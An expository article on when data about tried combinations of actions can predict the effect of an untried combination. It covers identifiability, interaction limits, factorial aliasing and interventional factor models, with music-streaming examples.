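# Predicting the effects of untried combinations of actions: when a learned sequence model can be trusted

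## The problem of predicting combinations of actions that were never tried

Doctors, biologists and online services often apply several actions to the same person or cell, together or one after another. Their records cover only some of the possible combinations, and they may well need to decide next about a combination that nobody has tried. In *Intervention Generalization*, Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023) describe a laboratory that has knocked out several genes and measured the results. They ask whether the laboratory has enough information to predict the effect of a new combination of knockouts, a task they call intervention generalization.

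Data on the combinations that were tried often don't determine the effect of a new one, even if they come from a flawless experiment of unlimited size. Predicting that effect from the data requires a structural assumption, which is a restriction on how effects combine that links the untried combination to the tried ones. One obvious approach is to train a generic sequence model on the tried combinations and then give it the new one. Such a model is a flexible network for processing sequences, such as a recurrent network or a transformer, with no built-in rule for combining the effects of actions. It outputs a number whether or not the data support it.

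### Units, actions and regimes

In a music service, for example, the users are the units, meaning the people or systems that receive actions and whose behaviour the service measures. An action is something the service does to a user, such as promoting a podcast on the home screen or sending a message inside the app. Spotify's *Experimenting with Machine Learning to Target In-App Messaging* describes how the company compared messaging everyone, messaging no one and letting a model pick the recipients, and then tested the model in a randomised experiment.

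The baseline, labeled 0, is the default condition in which the service takes no action. Yu, Koukorinis and colleagues (2024), who study a setting of this kind in *Structured Learning of Compositional Sequential Interventions*, give every other action an arbitrary label 1, 2, 3 and so on. The label covers everything about the action, including how long it lasts. A second five-dollar credit gets a different label from the first because a repeated action may not have the same effect.

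A regime specifies every action a unit receives and when. Over four weeks, for example, the regime (0, A, 0, B) gives a user A in the second week and B in the fourth. Swapping A and B gives a different regime, which may have a different outcome. Training regimes are the ones we have data for, and the target regime is the unseen one whose outcome we want to predict.

The quantity to predict is E[Y | do(a)], the average over users of an outcome Y (say, minutes of podcast listening per day) when an intervention sets the regime to a. As Pearl explains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), the do operator replaces the mechanism that normally sets the action with a constant and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. E[Y | do(B)] is therefore average listening if the service gave B to everyone. The ordinary conditional average E[Y | B] is average listening among the users who happened to get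 B, who may be unusual. To predict for one user, Yu and colleagues also condition on that user's recorded past and fixed characteristics.

### Why the regimes outnumber the data

With five options at each of 20 steps, there are 5^20 regimes, or about 9.5 × 10^13. For comparison, *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan, 2019) describes a public Spotify dataset of 160 million listening sessions, each with 10 to 20 interactions. Even if every session had followed a different 20-step regime, the dataset would cover fewer than two regimes in every million.

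Even without the time dimension, the number of combinations is very large when there are many actions. Agarwal, Agarwal and Vijaykumar (2023), in *Synthetic Combinations*, count N × 2^p average outcomes for N units and p actions that are each either on or off. With 30 actions, there are over a billion combinations per unit. For sequences of actions over time, Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025) note in *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* that the probability of a unit following a given sequence falls exponentially with the sequence's length, because it is a product of one probability per step.

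Restrictions can greatly reduce the number of regimes. If each of the four non-baseline actions may occur at most once in the 20 steps, only 146,001 regimes remain, and a large service could conceivably cover them all. But an organisation seldom tries everything it could. It may test two promotions separately but never together, in which case the difficulty arises with only four regimes.

### Three averages and a missing fourth

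Suppose the service has tried a baseline, action A alone and action B alone on large groups of users, but has never given anyone both actions. Average listening is 10 minutes a day at baseline, 20 under A and 30 under B.

One way to predict the missing average is to add the effects. A adds 10 minutes and B adds 20, so A and B together should give 10 + 10 + 20 = 40 minutes. Another way is to multiply them. A doubles listening and B triples it, so the two together should give 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 minutes. Both rules reproduce the three known averages exactly, so more data from those three regimes could not help us choose between them.

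Plenty of other answers fit equally well. Let a be 1 if the user receives A and 0 otherwise, let b do the same for B, and consider

f(a, b) = 10 + 10a + 20b + c·ab.

The product ab equals 1 only when both actions are present. It is 0 in every training regime, so the formula fits the training data perfectly for any value of c. In the target regime, the formula gives 40 + c.

| How the actions combine | c | Baseline | A | B | A with B |
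|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Effects multiply | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| A adds nothing once B is present | −10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Two promotions annoy users and cancel out | −30 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Nobody can listen for less than 0 or more than 1,440 minutes a day, so c must be between −40 and 1,400, but it could still be any value in that range.

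Assuming by default that actions do not interact can give different predictions on different scales. An interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for, and the size of that part depends on the scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, on trials that test two treatments at once, gives the formulas for two scales. Let p11 be the result under both treatments, p10 and p01 the results under each one alone, and p00 the result under neither. On the additive scale, the interaction is p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, and zero means no interaction. On the multiplicative scale, it is (p11 × p00)/(p10 × p01), and one means no interaction. For example, if p00 is 10, p10 is 20 and p01 is 30, a joint outcome of 40 gives 0 on the additive scale but about 0.67 on the multiplicative scale, while a joint outcome of 60 gives 20 on the additive scale and 1 on the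 multiplicative scale.

If A multiplies the baseline by r and B multiplies it by s, the additive and multiplicative predictions differ by baseline × (r − 1)(s − 1), which here is 10 × 1 × 2 = 20. With a nonzero baseline, they agree only when at least one of the actions has no effect. So "no interaction" is a usable assumption only after someone has chosen the scale, and the same is true of weaker assumptions that allow interactions among a few actions at a time.

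Training a generic sequence model on the three groups also amounts to choosing c, and the choice depends on the model's architecture and training method. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues see no clear reason why a nonlinear model with an off-the-shelf prior or regulariser (a built-in preference for some functions over others) should be informative about pairs of actions if no experiment contained more than one action.

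### Identifiability

A target quantity is identifiable if the assumptions, together with unlimited data from the training regimes, determine it uniquely. Under Pearl's formal definition, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and imply the same distribution of the data must also give the same value for the target quantity. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (2026) states the definition for a family of distributions, which may come from different experiments, and this is the version that suits a collection of training regimes.

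A target is not identifiable if two admissible models match on every training regime but differ on the target. The formulas with c = 0 and c = 20 are such a pair. If we assume that effects add, c must be 0 and the target is identifiable, with the value 40. If we assume that they multiply, the target is also identifiable, but with the value 60. Identifiability is therefore always relative to assumptions, which may be false. If the real figure is 25, adding and multiplying both give the wrong answer, even though the target is identifiable under either assumption.

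The same failure can arise from an ordinary-looking causal mechanism. In *Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models*, Kekić, Garrido Mejia and Schölkopf (2025) construct two models, each with two on/off actions and a hidden on/off cause. Left alone, the first action copies the hidden cause, and the second can be on only if the first action and the hidden cause are both on. In one model, the outcome requires both actions, the hidden cause and a chance factor. The other model differs only in that the outcome does not require the first action.

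Neither passive observation nor experiments that set one action at a time can distinguish these models. In all those conditions, whenever the second action and the hidden cause are on, the first action is on as well, so it makes no difference whether the outcome also requires the first action. The models differ only if somebody forces the first action off and the second on. Then the outcome never occurs in one model and occurs with probability p² in the other, where the hidden cause and the chance factor are each on with probability p. An estimator trained on single-action and observational data would make the same prediction in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

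### Confounding, estimation error and extrapolation

Non-identifiability of this kind is easy to mix up with two more familiar troubles.

Confounding occurs when the reason units received an action is also related to their outcomes. Suppose half the users listen for 4 minutes a day and half for 16, an average of 10, and B adds 20 minutes for everyone. Then E[Y | do(B)] is 30. If the service shows B only to the heavy listeners, recipients average 36 minutes and everyone else averages 4, so a naive comparison gives an effect of 32 minutes instead of 20. Random assignment removes the problem because who receives B no longer depends on listening habits.

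Estimation error comes from having too little data. Suppose individual listening times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes. With 100 users in each of the three groups, the standard error is about 2.6 minutes for the additive prediction of 40 and about 10.5 minutes for the multiplicative prediction of 60. With 10,000 users per group, the standard errors shrink to about 0.26 and 1.05 minutes.

Larger groups make each prediction more precise but leave the 20-minute gap between the two predictions unchanged. The gap is due to extrapolation, the problem of having no data at the target regime. Randomisation doesn't help either, because a fair lottery among baseline, A and B still assigns nobody to A with B. A fourth group that received both actions would supply the missing data, but adding it means changing which regimes the experiment runs. Yu and colleagues therefore treat causal extrapolation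 as a separate problem, which remains even when the data are fully randomised.

Even a single action can require extrapolation if the service keeps it running for longer than the experiment lasted. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) considers short trials of changes that a company then leaves in place, such as a new recommendation algorithm. Randomisation guarantees that both versions of the algorithm appear in the trial, but the trial may not include users in the condition they will reach after a year of the new version.

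The distinction between estimation error and extrapolation is less sharp than these examples suggest, because an empty cell in a table can have two explanations. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a small dataset in which one subgroup has 15 people who took the action and none who did not. If people in that subgroup cannot avoid the action, no sample size will fill the cell, and the average effect for the whole population is not identifiable without further assumptions. If each of them instead had a 1% chance of avoiding it, a larger sample would eventually include someone who did. The table is the same in both cases, so only outside knowledge can distinguish them.

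By this standard, no regime would be impossible under a service that picked one of five options at random at each of 20 steps, but each regime would have only about a one in 10^14 chance of occurring. Nearly all regimes would be missing from any dataset the service could collect, and predicting the effect of one of them would require the same kind of assumption as if the service had ruled it out.

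A statistical model fills an empty cell by adding an assumption. When Zivich and colleagues fit their table with a logistic regression that excludes an interaction between the two background variables, the estimated chance of going without the action in the empty cell is no longer zero. A random forest, a much more flexible method, gives similar estimates when each final group must contain at least ten people. When the minimum is five, it can return a chance of exactly zero, and the analysis breaks down. The minimum group size, which most users would regard as a technical detail, therefore served as an assumption.

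### Sequential ignorability

When actions unfold over time, confounding can arise after the start. For example, the service might send B in the second week mainly to users whose listening dropped in the first. Sequential ignorability is the condition that addresses this. As Hess and colleagues state it, the action at time t must be independent of the potential outcome (the outcome the unit would have under a specified sequence of actions), given the recorded history of outcomes, characteristics and actions up to that time. A service can satisfy the condition by randomising at every step, with chances that depend only on recorded history. With data from ordinary operations, the condition requires that the record include everything that influenced both the choice of actions and the outcome.

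Even then, the analyst has to average correctly. Hess and colleagues warn against simply selecting units that share a starting history and later received the target actions, because later actions may depend on what happened in between. One valid calculation works backwards. For each possible history at the last step, the analyst averages the outcome among units that received the target action there. The analyst then moves back a step, averages those values over the histories that follow the target action at that earlier step, and repeats this back to the present. Each stage requires units with the relevant history that received the target action. If no user who had received A later received B, the average at that stage is undefined, even if sequential ignorability holds.

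From here on, we assume sequential ignorability unless we note otherwise. Yu and colleagues also assume it, to focus on sequences of actions that are absent from the training data.

### Why labels give no notion of nearness

We can use data on nearby doses to draw conclusions about an untried dose if we assume that the average outcome changes gradually with dose. Suppose patients on 40 mg of a drug average 12 on some scale and patients on 60 mg average 14. If the average cannot change by more than 0.3 per milligram, it must lie between 11 and 15 at 50 mg, even though nobody took that dose. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, point out that analysts of continuous treatments routinely have to borrow from neighbouring data points, since a finite sample leaves almost every exact dose unobserved. The analysts must then decide how close those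 points need to be. The theory relies on the same idea. Gill and Robins (2001), in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data*, extended the methods for sequences of actions from categorical to continuous treatments by adding continuity assumptions.

Yu and colleagues note that there is no obvious criterion for interpolating between strings of category labels. If action 1 is a podcast promotion, action 2 a message and action 3 a gift of credit, the message is not halfway between the other two, because the numbering is arbitrary. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues account for this in their theory by letting the outcome distributions of any two regimes differ arbitrarily unless an explicit assumption connects them.

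We could invent a distance between regimes, for instance by counting the positions at which they differ. In the listening example, A with B is then one step from both A alone and B alone. Averaging these two neighbours amounts to assuming a rule for combining effects, and the rule is unattractive because it predicts 25 minutes for A with B, less than B achieves by itself.

Data on many doses do not entirely remove the difficulty. Suppose the data cover many doses of drug A without B and many doses of drug B without A. The product of the two doses is a smooth function that is zero throughout those data, so we can add any multiple of it to a model without changing the fit, as with c in the listening example. Assuming smoothness limits the possible error when a small dose of one drug is added to the other, but the possible error grows as both doses increase.

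## Limits on how actions interact

In the listening example, only one combination was missing, so only one number, c, was unknown. With more actions, there are many such numbers. A common way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that actions interact only a few at a time, so that pairs may have effects beyond those of their members alone, but larger groups add nothing further.

### Writing the outcome as a sum over subsets

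Suppose there are p actions, each on or off, and leave timing aside for the moment. Let x_A be 1 if action A is on and 0 otherwise, and likewise for the others. For three actions, we can write the average outcome as

f(x) = β₀ + β_A x_A + β_B x_B + β_C x_C + β_AB x_A x_B + β_AC x_A x_C + β_BC x_B x_C + β_ABC x_A x_B x_C.

A product of x's equals 1 only when all the actions in it are on, so the outcome under a combination is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets. With only A and B on, the outcome is β₀ + β_A + β_B + β_AB.

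We can calculate the coefficients from a complete table of averages, starting with the baseline and moving to larger combinations. β₀ is the baseline average. β_A is the average under A alone minus the baseline. β_AB is what remains of the average under A with B after we subtract β₀, β_A and β_B. Each larger combination adds one new coefficient, equal to the part of its average that the coefficients for its smaller subsets don't account for. There are 2^p coefficients for 2^p combinations, and any table of averages has exactly one such expansion. The full expansion therefore places no restriction on the averages, so it can't predict a missing entry.

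It becomes an assumption when we set all coefficients above some order to zero.

| Highest order allowed | Terms for p = 10 | Terms for p = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 11 | 31 |
| Pairs | 56 | 466 |
| Triples | 176 | 4,526 |
| No limit | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 |

Many papers, including *Synthetic Combinations*, code off as −1 instead of 0, which changes what the coefficients mean. With 0 and 1, β_A is the effect of A when everything else is off. With −1 and 1, the coefficient reflects the main effect, which is the effect of A averaged over all settings of the other actions. If A adds 10 minutes without B and 30 minutes with B, β_A is 10 but the main effect is 20. A limit on the order allows the same set of functions under either coding, so what follows holds for both.

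The expansion can also describe sequences if we count "A in week 2" as a separate action. With 20 steps and four non-baseline actions, a model with single effects and pairs has 1 + 80 + 3,040 = 3,121 terms, compared with 9.5 × 10^13 possible regimes. But the model treats the effects of A in week 2 and A in week 3 as unrelated, so the data must cover both.

### Three actions without a three-way interaction

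Suppose average listening is 10 minutes at baseline, 14 under A, 13 under B and 9 under C. The single effects are then +4, +3 and −1. The service has also tried each pair.

| Pair | Observed average | Sum of baseline and single effects | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 20 | 17 | +3 |
| A with C | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| B with C | 13 | 12 | +1 |

Nobody has received all three. If there is no three-way interaction, the average for the triple is the baseline plus the single effects plus the pair interactions, or 10 + 4 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 1 = 19. In terms of the observed averages, this is

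20 + 12 + 13 − 14 − 13 − 9 + 10 = 19.

Single effects alone would give 16.

The assumption means that the interaction between any two of the actions does not depend on the third. Without C, A and B together add 3 minutes beyond their separate effects. With C on throughout, they add 19 − 12 − 13 + 9, which is again 3. If the true average for all three actions together were 25, C would raise the interaction between A and B from 3 to 9, and the three-way interaction would be 6. Huang, in *STAT 222 Lecture 13-14 Chapter 7 General Factorial Designs*, defines the three-way interaction by this kind of contrast, which adds and subtracts eight averages. With only seven of the eight observed, the data don't determine its value.

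### A test for any set of training regimes

Real training data seldom consist of a neat set of singles and pairs, so it helps to have a test that works for any collection of regimes. Describe each regime a by a vector φ(a) of m known features, and suppose that

E[Y | do(a)] = w₁φ₁(a) + … + w_mφ_m(a),

where the weights w may take any values. In a model with single effects and pairs, the features are the number 1, the on/off indicators and their pairwise products. Unlimited data from the training regimes a₁, …, a_n then determine the outcome at a target a* exactly when we can find numbers λ₁, …, λ_n such that

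φ(a*) = λ₁φ(a₁) + … + λ_nφ(a_n).

If such numbers exist, the target average is the same combination of the training averages, whatever the weights are. If they don't exist, φ(a*) has a nonzero part v that is perpendicular to the space the training vectors span. Adding a multiple of v to the weights leaves every training average unchanged, but it can change the target average by any amount because v is not perpendicular to φ(a*). The number c in the listening example was such a multiple.

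To apply the test, an analyst can stack the training vectors as the rows of a matrix and check whether adding the target's vector as another row raises the rank. If it does, the target is not identifiable. The calculation uses no outcomes, so the analyst can do it before the experiment starts.

*Synthetic Combinations* gives a version of the condition, called "horizontal span inclusion", for individual units that each have their own short list of nonzero terms. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove an analogous result for the logarithm of a probability density instead of the average.

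When the first feature is always 1, the λ's must sum to 1. But they may be negative or larger than 1, so the target average can lie well outside the range of the training averages.

#### Single effects only

If actions don't interact, the baseline and the p single actions determine every combination. For a target with k actions, we add the averages for its k single actions and subtract the baseline average k − 1 times. Other designs also work. For example, data on the baseline, B, and A with B determine A alone, because its vector is φ(AB) − φ(B) + φ(0).

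If A and B only ever appeared together, the outcomes for the baseline, C alone, and A with B would still determine the outcome for all three actions together. The outcome for A with C would remain undetermined, because the data wouldn't separate A's effect from B's.

#### Single effects and pairs

Data on the baseline, all singles and all pairs determine every larger combination. For a target with k actions, the prediction is

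(sum of the pair averages) − (k − 2) × (sum of the single averages) + ½(k − 1)(k − 2) × baseline.

With k = 3, this is the formula that gave 19. With k = 10, the formula adds the 45 pair averages, subtracts 8 times the sum of the ten single averages, and adds 36 times the baseline.

These large weights magnify estimation error. If individual listening times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes and each regime has 10,000 users, each training average has a standard error of 0.15 minutes. The standard error of the prediction is about 0.4 minutes for three actions but 6.7 minutes for ten. Small violations of the assumption also accumulate. A combination of ten actions contains 120 triples, so three-way interactions averaging half a minute would shift its outcome by 60 minutes, even without higher-order interactions. A combination of three actions contains only one triple, so its outcome would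 shift by half a minute on average.

#### One pair missing

Suppose the service has tried everything in the three-action example except B with C. The feature x_B x_C is then 0 in every training regime, so the test fails both for B with C and for the triple. The difference between their averages is still identifiable, although neither average is known. Adding A to B with C raises the average by 20 + 12 − 14 − 13 − 9 + 10 = 6 minutes.

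With ten actions and one pair missing, the test fails for the 256 combinations that contain both members of that pair and succeeds for the other 768. Data on any one of the 256 would determine the effects of the other 255, because only one coefficient is unknown.

Outside knowledge can also fill the gap. If B and C are known to work through separate channels, an analyst might set β_BC to zero and keep the other pairwise terms. More generally, an analyst can list the interactions to allow, provided that the list includes every subset of each group of actions on it. Data on only the listed combinations then determine the effects of all the others. Yi and colleagues prove a result of this form for log densities.

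### Aliasing in fractional designs

Designers of experiments have long worked with this limit. In a fractional factorial design, they run only a chosen fraction of the possible combinations to save money. Suppose the service runs four of the eight combinations in the three-action example, and the triple actually averages 19. The table marks each action + when on and − when off, and A×B is the product of the signs for A and B.

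| Regime | A | B | C | A×B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | + | − | − | − | 14 |
| B alone | − | + | − | − | 13 |
| C alone | − | − | + | + | 9 |
| A, B and C | + | + | + | + | 19 |

The columns for C and A×B are identical, so an apparent effect of C could just as well be an interaction between A and B. Statisticians call the two effects aliased. Over all eight combinations, C lowers listening by 1 minute on average, and the A–B interaction, measured as the average where the signs for A and B match minus the average where they differ, is 1.5 minutes. The service can estimate only the sum of these two effects from the four regimes, however many users it enrols. The regimes with C average 14 minutes and those without it average 13.5, so C appears to add half a minute, which is the sum −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

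The linear-combination test leads to the same conclusion. If the model includes only single effects, all four missing combinations are identifiable, though the predictions may be wrong. For example, the predicted baseline is (14 + 13 + 9 − 19)/2 = 8.5, but the true value is 10. If the model also includes pairwise interactions, none of the four is identifiable.

In practice, analysts break such ties with rules of thumb about which effects are likely. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) describes two of them. Effect hierarchy is the assumption that lower-order effects matter more than higher-order ones. Effect heredity, in the strong form that the statistical software maker JMP (2026) defines, allows a model to contain an interaction only if it also contains every lower-order effect among the same actions. The weak form requires only a chain of these effects,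 such as B and BC for the interaction ABC. An analyst who applied hierarchy to the example would attribute the half minute to C, and so get the direction of C's effect wrong.

Some designs alias effects only partially. The columns for a single effect and an interaction are then correlated but not identical, so an analyst has some power to choose between explanations if only a few effects are nonzero. *Recent Developments in Nonregular Fractional Factorial Designs* (2008) reviews a strategy that Hamada and Wu proposed in 1992 for such designs. The analyst first identifies the important single effects, then considers interactions that involve at least one of them, and repeats. The original analysis of an experiment published by Hunter, Hodi and Eager in 1982 identified two factors, one of them on weak evidence (a p value of around 0.2). Hamada and Wu showed that looking at single effects alone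 had been misleading.

Analysts may be able to separate even completely aliased effects by considering a different set of candidate effects. *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions* (2017) uses conditional main effects, the effects of one action at a fixed setting of another. If a single conditional effect explains a pattern that would otherwise require a main effect and an interaction, the analyst may prefer it. The averages are the same as before, so the choice between the explanations depends on this preference, which is a structural assumption, though it may well be a reasonable one.

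All these methods restrict the weights, typically by requiring most of them to be zero. The linear-combination test allows any weights, so these methods can sometimes determine a target that fails the test.

### The scale of the outcome

The choice of scale still matters when the model allows some interactions. Suppose A doubles listening, B triples it and C doubles it, from a baseline of 10 minutes. Average listening is then 20, 30 and 20 minutes for A, B and C alone, 60, 40 and 60 for the pairs AB, AC and BC, and 120 for all three together. On the logarithmic scale there are no interactions. On the scale of minutes, a model limited to pairwise interactions predicts 60 + 40 + 60 − 20 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 100 for all three, so it misses a three-way interaction of 20 minutes.

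If each action i multiplies the outcome by 1 + e_i, the interaction among any group of actions, measured in minutes, is the baseline times the product of their e's. With a baseline of 10 minutes, if each action raises listening by 10%, a pair interaction is 0.1 minutes and a three-way interaction is 0.01. If each action doubles listening, interactions of every order are 10 minutes. So ignoring interactions above a certain order may work well for mild actions and fail for strong ones, even when the mechanism is the same. In the earlier three-action example, where the effects are moderate, allowing pair interactions but no three-way interaction on the logarithmic scale gives 19.05 minutes instead of 19.

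The linear-combination test also works on the logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of an average can be calculated from the average. The assumption is different if the logarithm of each user's listening time is taken before averaging. It then gives a prediction of average log minutes, and converting this to average minutes also requires knowing how the outcomes are spread.

When an outcome has a ceiling or a floor, it is hard to avoid choosing a scale on which to add effects. If 60% of patients recover at baseline and 90% recover under each of two treatments alone, adding the effects in percentage points predicts that 120% recover under both. Adding them in log-odds predicts about 98%. Domingue (2022) uses geometry, algebra and simulations to show that a model poorly suited to the outcome variable often produces false interactions, and recommends that studies of interactions routinely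 examine the outcome's distribution.

Rescaling can't remove every interaction. In the three-action example, C lowers listening from 10 to 9 minutes at baseline but leaves it at 13 when B is on. On any scale that preserves the order of the outcomes, C still causes a drop in the first case and none in the second, so B and C interact on all such scales.

### How often low-order effects dominate

Complete factorial experiments include every combination, so they provide evidence about whether a limit on the order of interactions is plausible. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) analysed 46 such experiments from journals and textbooks. Li also published the survey with Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey. The experiments came from fields such as materials, manufacturing, mechanical engineering and chemistry, and nearly all had three or four factors, each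 at two levels. Many measured several outcomes, so there were 113 responses in all. Li classified each effect as active or inactive using the Lenth method, which compares it with a noise level estimated from the smaller effects in the same experiment.

| Type of effect | Possible effects | Active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% |
| Two-factor interactions | 569 | 63 | 11% |
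| Three-factor interactions | 383 | 26 | 6.8% |
| Four-factor interactions | 141 | 4 | 2.8% |

Li's text also gives lower shares for two- and three-factor interactions, 7.4% and 2.2%, but they do not match these counts. The median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice as large as the median three-factor interaction. The data also fit heredity well. A two-factor interaction was active in 33% of cases when both of its main effects were active, 4.5% when one was, and 0.48% when neither was.

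This supports hierarchy as a tendency reasonably well, but gives much less reason to set high-order terms to zero. An experiment with seven factors has 35 possible three-factor interactions. If each independently had a 6.8% chance of being active, the chance that at least one was active would be over 90%. Li also found many interactions larger than the median main effect.

The percentages also depend on how effects are classified. The Lenth method treats the smaller effects as noise, which assumes that most effects are negligible, so it is poorly suited to detecting cases where most are not. An effect classified as inactive may still be nonzero. On the other hand, experimenters often drop unpromising factors before running a full factorial, which Li warns may have inflated all the percentages.

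A later survey, *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs* by Weese, Ockuly and colleagues, found a higher share of active interactions than Li's. It covered a stratified random sample of 134 papers published between 1990 and 2014, with 263 responses. Response surface designs use more than two levels per factor, so they can also measure curvature, which does not arise for on/off actions. At p < 0.05, 58% of main effects, 21% of two-factor interactions and 45% of curvature terms were active. Correcting for multiple testing lowered these to 52%, 16% and 38%. The higher share of interactions may be partly due to the different criterion for counting an effect as active. The relative sizes of effects agree closely with those in Li's survey, with the median main effect about 3.7 times the median interaction.

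The models in this second survey contained no interactions above pairs, so the survey gives no direct count of higher-order interactions. However, of the 255 responses that could be tested for lack of fit, 89 (about 35%) failed the test. Possible causes include three-way interactions and more complicated curvature.

The surveys don firmly establish whether a sum of single effects will be too high or too low. Li found that active two-factor interactions were mostly synergistic, meaning that when both factors are set to raise the response, the interaction tends to raise it further. Weese and colleagues, using a different definition, found that about 28% of interactions reinforced both main effects, about 28% opposed both, and the other 44% involved main effects of opposite sign.

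Researchers often leave interactions out even when they have the data to estimate them. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) examined 27 factorial experiments in five leading economics journals and found that 19 used models without interactions (*Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*). Such models have more statistical power if the interactions are zero but give incorrect inferences otherwise. Their frequent use in published work is therefore poor evidence that effects add.

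### When higher orders matter

A factor can matter even when its main effect is small, as one experiment in Li's survey shows. A clutch manufacturer tested all 128 combinations of seven factors and measured drag, the unwanted torque that a disengaged clutch still transmits. Of the 127 possible effects, 21 were active: 5 main effects, 9 two-factor interactions and 7 three-factor interactions. Grooves in the friction material had almost no main effect, yet they took part in five of the nine active two-factor interactions. They raised drag at one rotation speed and lowered it at the other, so the two effects nearly cancelled on average. Analysing the logarithm of drag instead increased the number of active two-factor interactions from nine to twelve.

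High-order interactions also arise from simple logic. Suppose an outcome occurs only when three conditions are met, and each of three actions meets one of them. Taking any one or two of the actions then gives the same result as the baseline, so a model limited to pairwise interactions predicts that taking all three will also have no effect.

Redundancy is worse. Suppose any one of several actions is enough to raise the outcome from 0 to 1, and further actions add nothing. All singles and pairs average 1. For three actions, the pair model predicts 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, as if the third action undid the work of the other two. For five actions, it predicts 10 − 15 = −5, while single effects alone predict 5 and the truth is 1. Here, allowing pairs makes the prediction worse, because the model has learned correctly that each pair falls short of the sum of its parts and then subtracts that shortfall ten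 times over. (Drug and gene experiments, where redundancy is a live possibility, come later.)

A different restriction suits outcomes that depend on a few actions in complicated ways. *Synthetic Combinations* discusses k-juntas, functions in which only k of the p actions matter but those k may interact at every order. If three known actions out of ten matter, the expansion has 8 terms instead of 1,024, and data on the 8 combinations of those three determine everything. If nobody knows which three matter, there are 120 candidate sets, and the training regimes must vary enough to tell them apart. In either case, the data must include the three relevant actions together, because a k-junta lets us ignore the other seven actions but doesn't let us predict the effect of an untried combination of the three.

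## Probability models that split into factors

Limits on interactions restrict the average of a single outcome, but experimenters often measure many outcomes. For example, a laboratory may record the levels of a dozen proteins in each cell and know which proteins each drug acts on. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues use this kind of knowledge in their interventional factor model to restrict the joint distribution of all the measurements.

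### The model and its assumptions

Let x stand for all the measurements on one unit, and let s = (s₁, …, s_d) be the regime, with sᵢ equal to 1 if action i is on and 0 if it is off. (The theory also covers actions with more than two settings.) Write p(x; s) for the probability density of x under regime s. The model is

p(x; s) ∝ f₁(x; actions in group 1) × f₂(x; actions in group 2) × … × f_l(x; actions in group l).

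Each factor f is an unknown positive function of some or all of the measurements, and only the actions in its group can change it. The groups may overlap. The symbol ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a constant that doesn't depend on x. We don't need to know this constant, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the model limits interactions on the scale of log densities. In the simplest case, the measurement is yes/no and each action has its own factor. Multiplying the factors then adds the actions' effects in log-odds, as in the earlier example of recovery rates.

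The analyst has to supply the groups, for example from knowledge of which proteins a drug binds to. Many causal models require more because they use a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. But proteins regulate one another in loops, and biologists often see only a snapshot of the process. The factor model has no arrows, so it allows feedback, and it also allows unmeasured variables.

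The model assumes that the same grouping holds in every regime, including the untried ones. The snapshots must also come from the same well-defined moment after the actions, and the model gives no predictions for other moments. To predict an outcome Y that is not among the measurements x, Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues assume that the actions affect Y only through x. The predicted average of Y is then the average of E[Y | x] over the predicted distribution of x. This prediction may be wrong if, for example, a drug also affects Y through an unmeasured protein. The analyst can avoid this assumption by including Y in x.

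The model can include unmeasured variables, but they can cause two actions to share a factor. Suppose action 1 changes a factor f₁(x₁, h; s₁), action 2 changes a factor f₂(x₂, h; s₂), and nobody measures h. To get the distribution of x₁ and x₂, we have to sum the product f₁f₂ over all values of h. The result is generally a single factor that depends on both measurements and both actions. The model is still correct, but it no longer helps us predict what the two actions do together.

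### A chain of three actions

Suppose there are three actions and

p(x; s₁, s₂, s₃) ∝ f₁(x; s₁, s₂) × f₂(x; s₂, s₃).

Actions 1 and 2 may interact in any way, and so may actions 2 and 3, but actions 1 and 3 never appear in the same factor. We have data on the regimes 110, 010 and 011 and want to predict 111. Leaving x out of the notation, we can write the first two regimes as

p(110) ∝ f₁(11) × f₂(10)

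p(010) ∝ f₁(01) × f₂(10).

Action 2 is on and action 3 is off in both, so f₂ cancels when we divide:

p(110) / p(010) ∝ f₁(11) / f₁(01).

This ratio describes what action 1 does when action 2 is on. Action 3 does not appear in it, so the ratio is the same whether action 3 is on or off. The third training regime has action 3 on:

p(011) ∝ f₁(01) × f₂(11).

Multiplying it by the ratio cancels f₁(01) and leaves the target:

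p(011) × p(110) / p(010) ∝ f₁(11) × f₂(11) ∝ p(111).

Suppose the music service classes its users as light, medium or heavy listeners, who average 5, 20 and 60 minutes a day in every regime.

| | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(010) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 20.5 |
| p(110) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 46.5 |
| p(011) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 41.0 |
| p(011) × p(110) / p(010) | 0.040 | 0.133 | 2.100 | |
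| Predicted p(111) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 56.7 |

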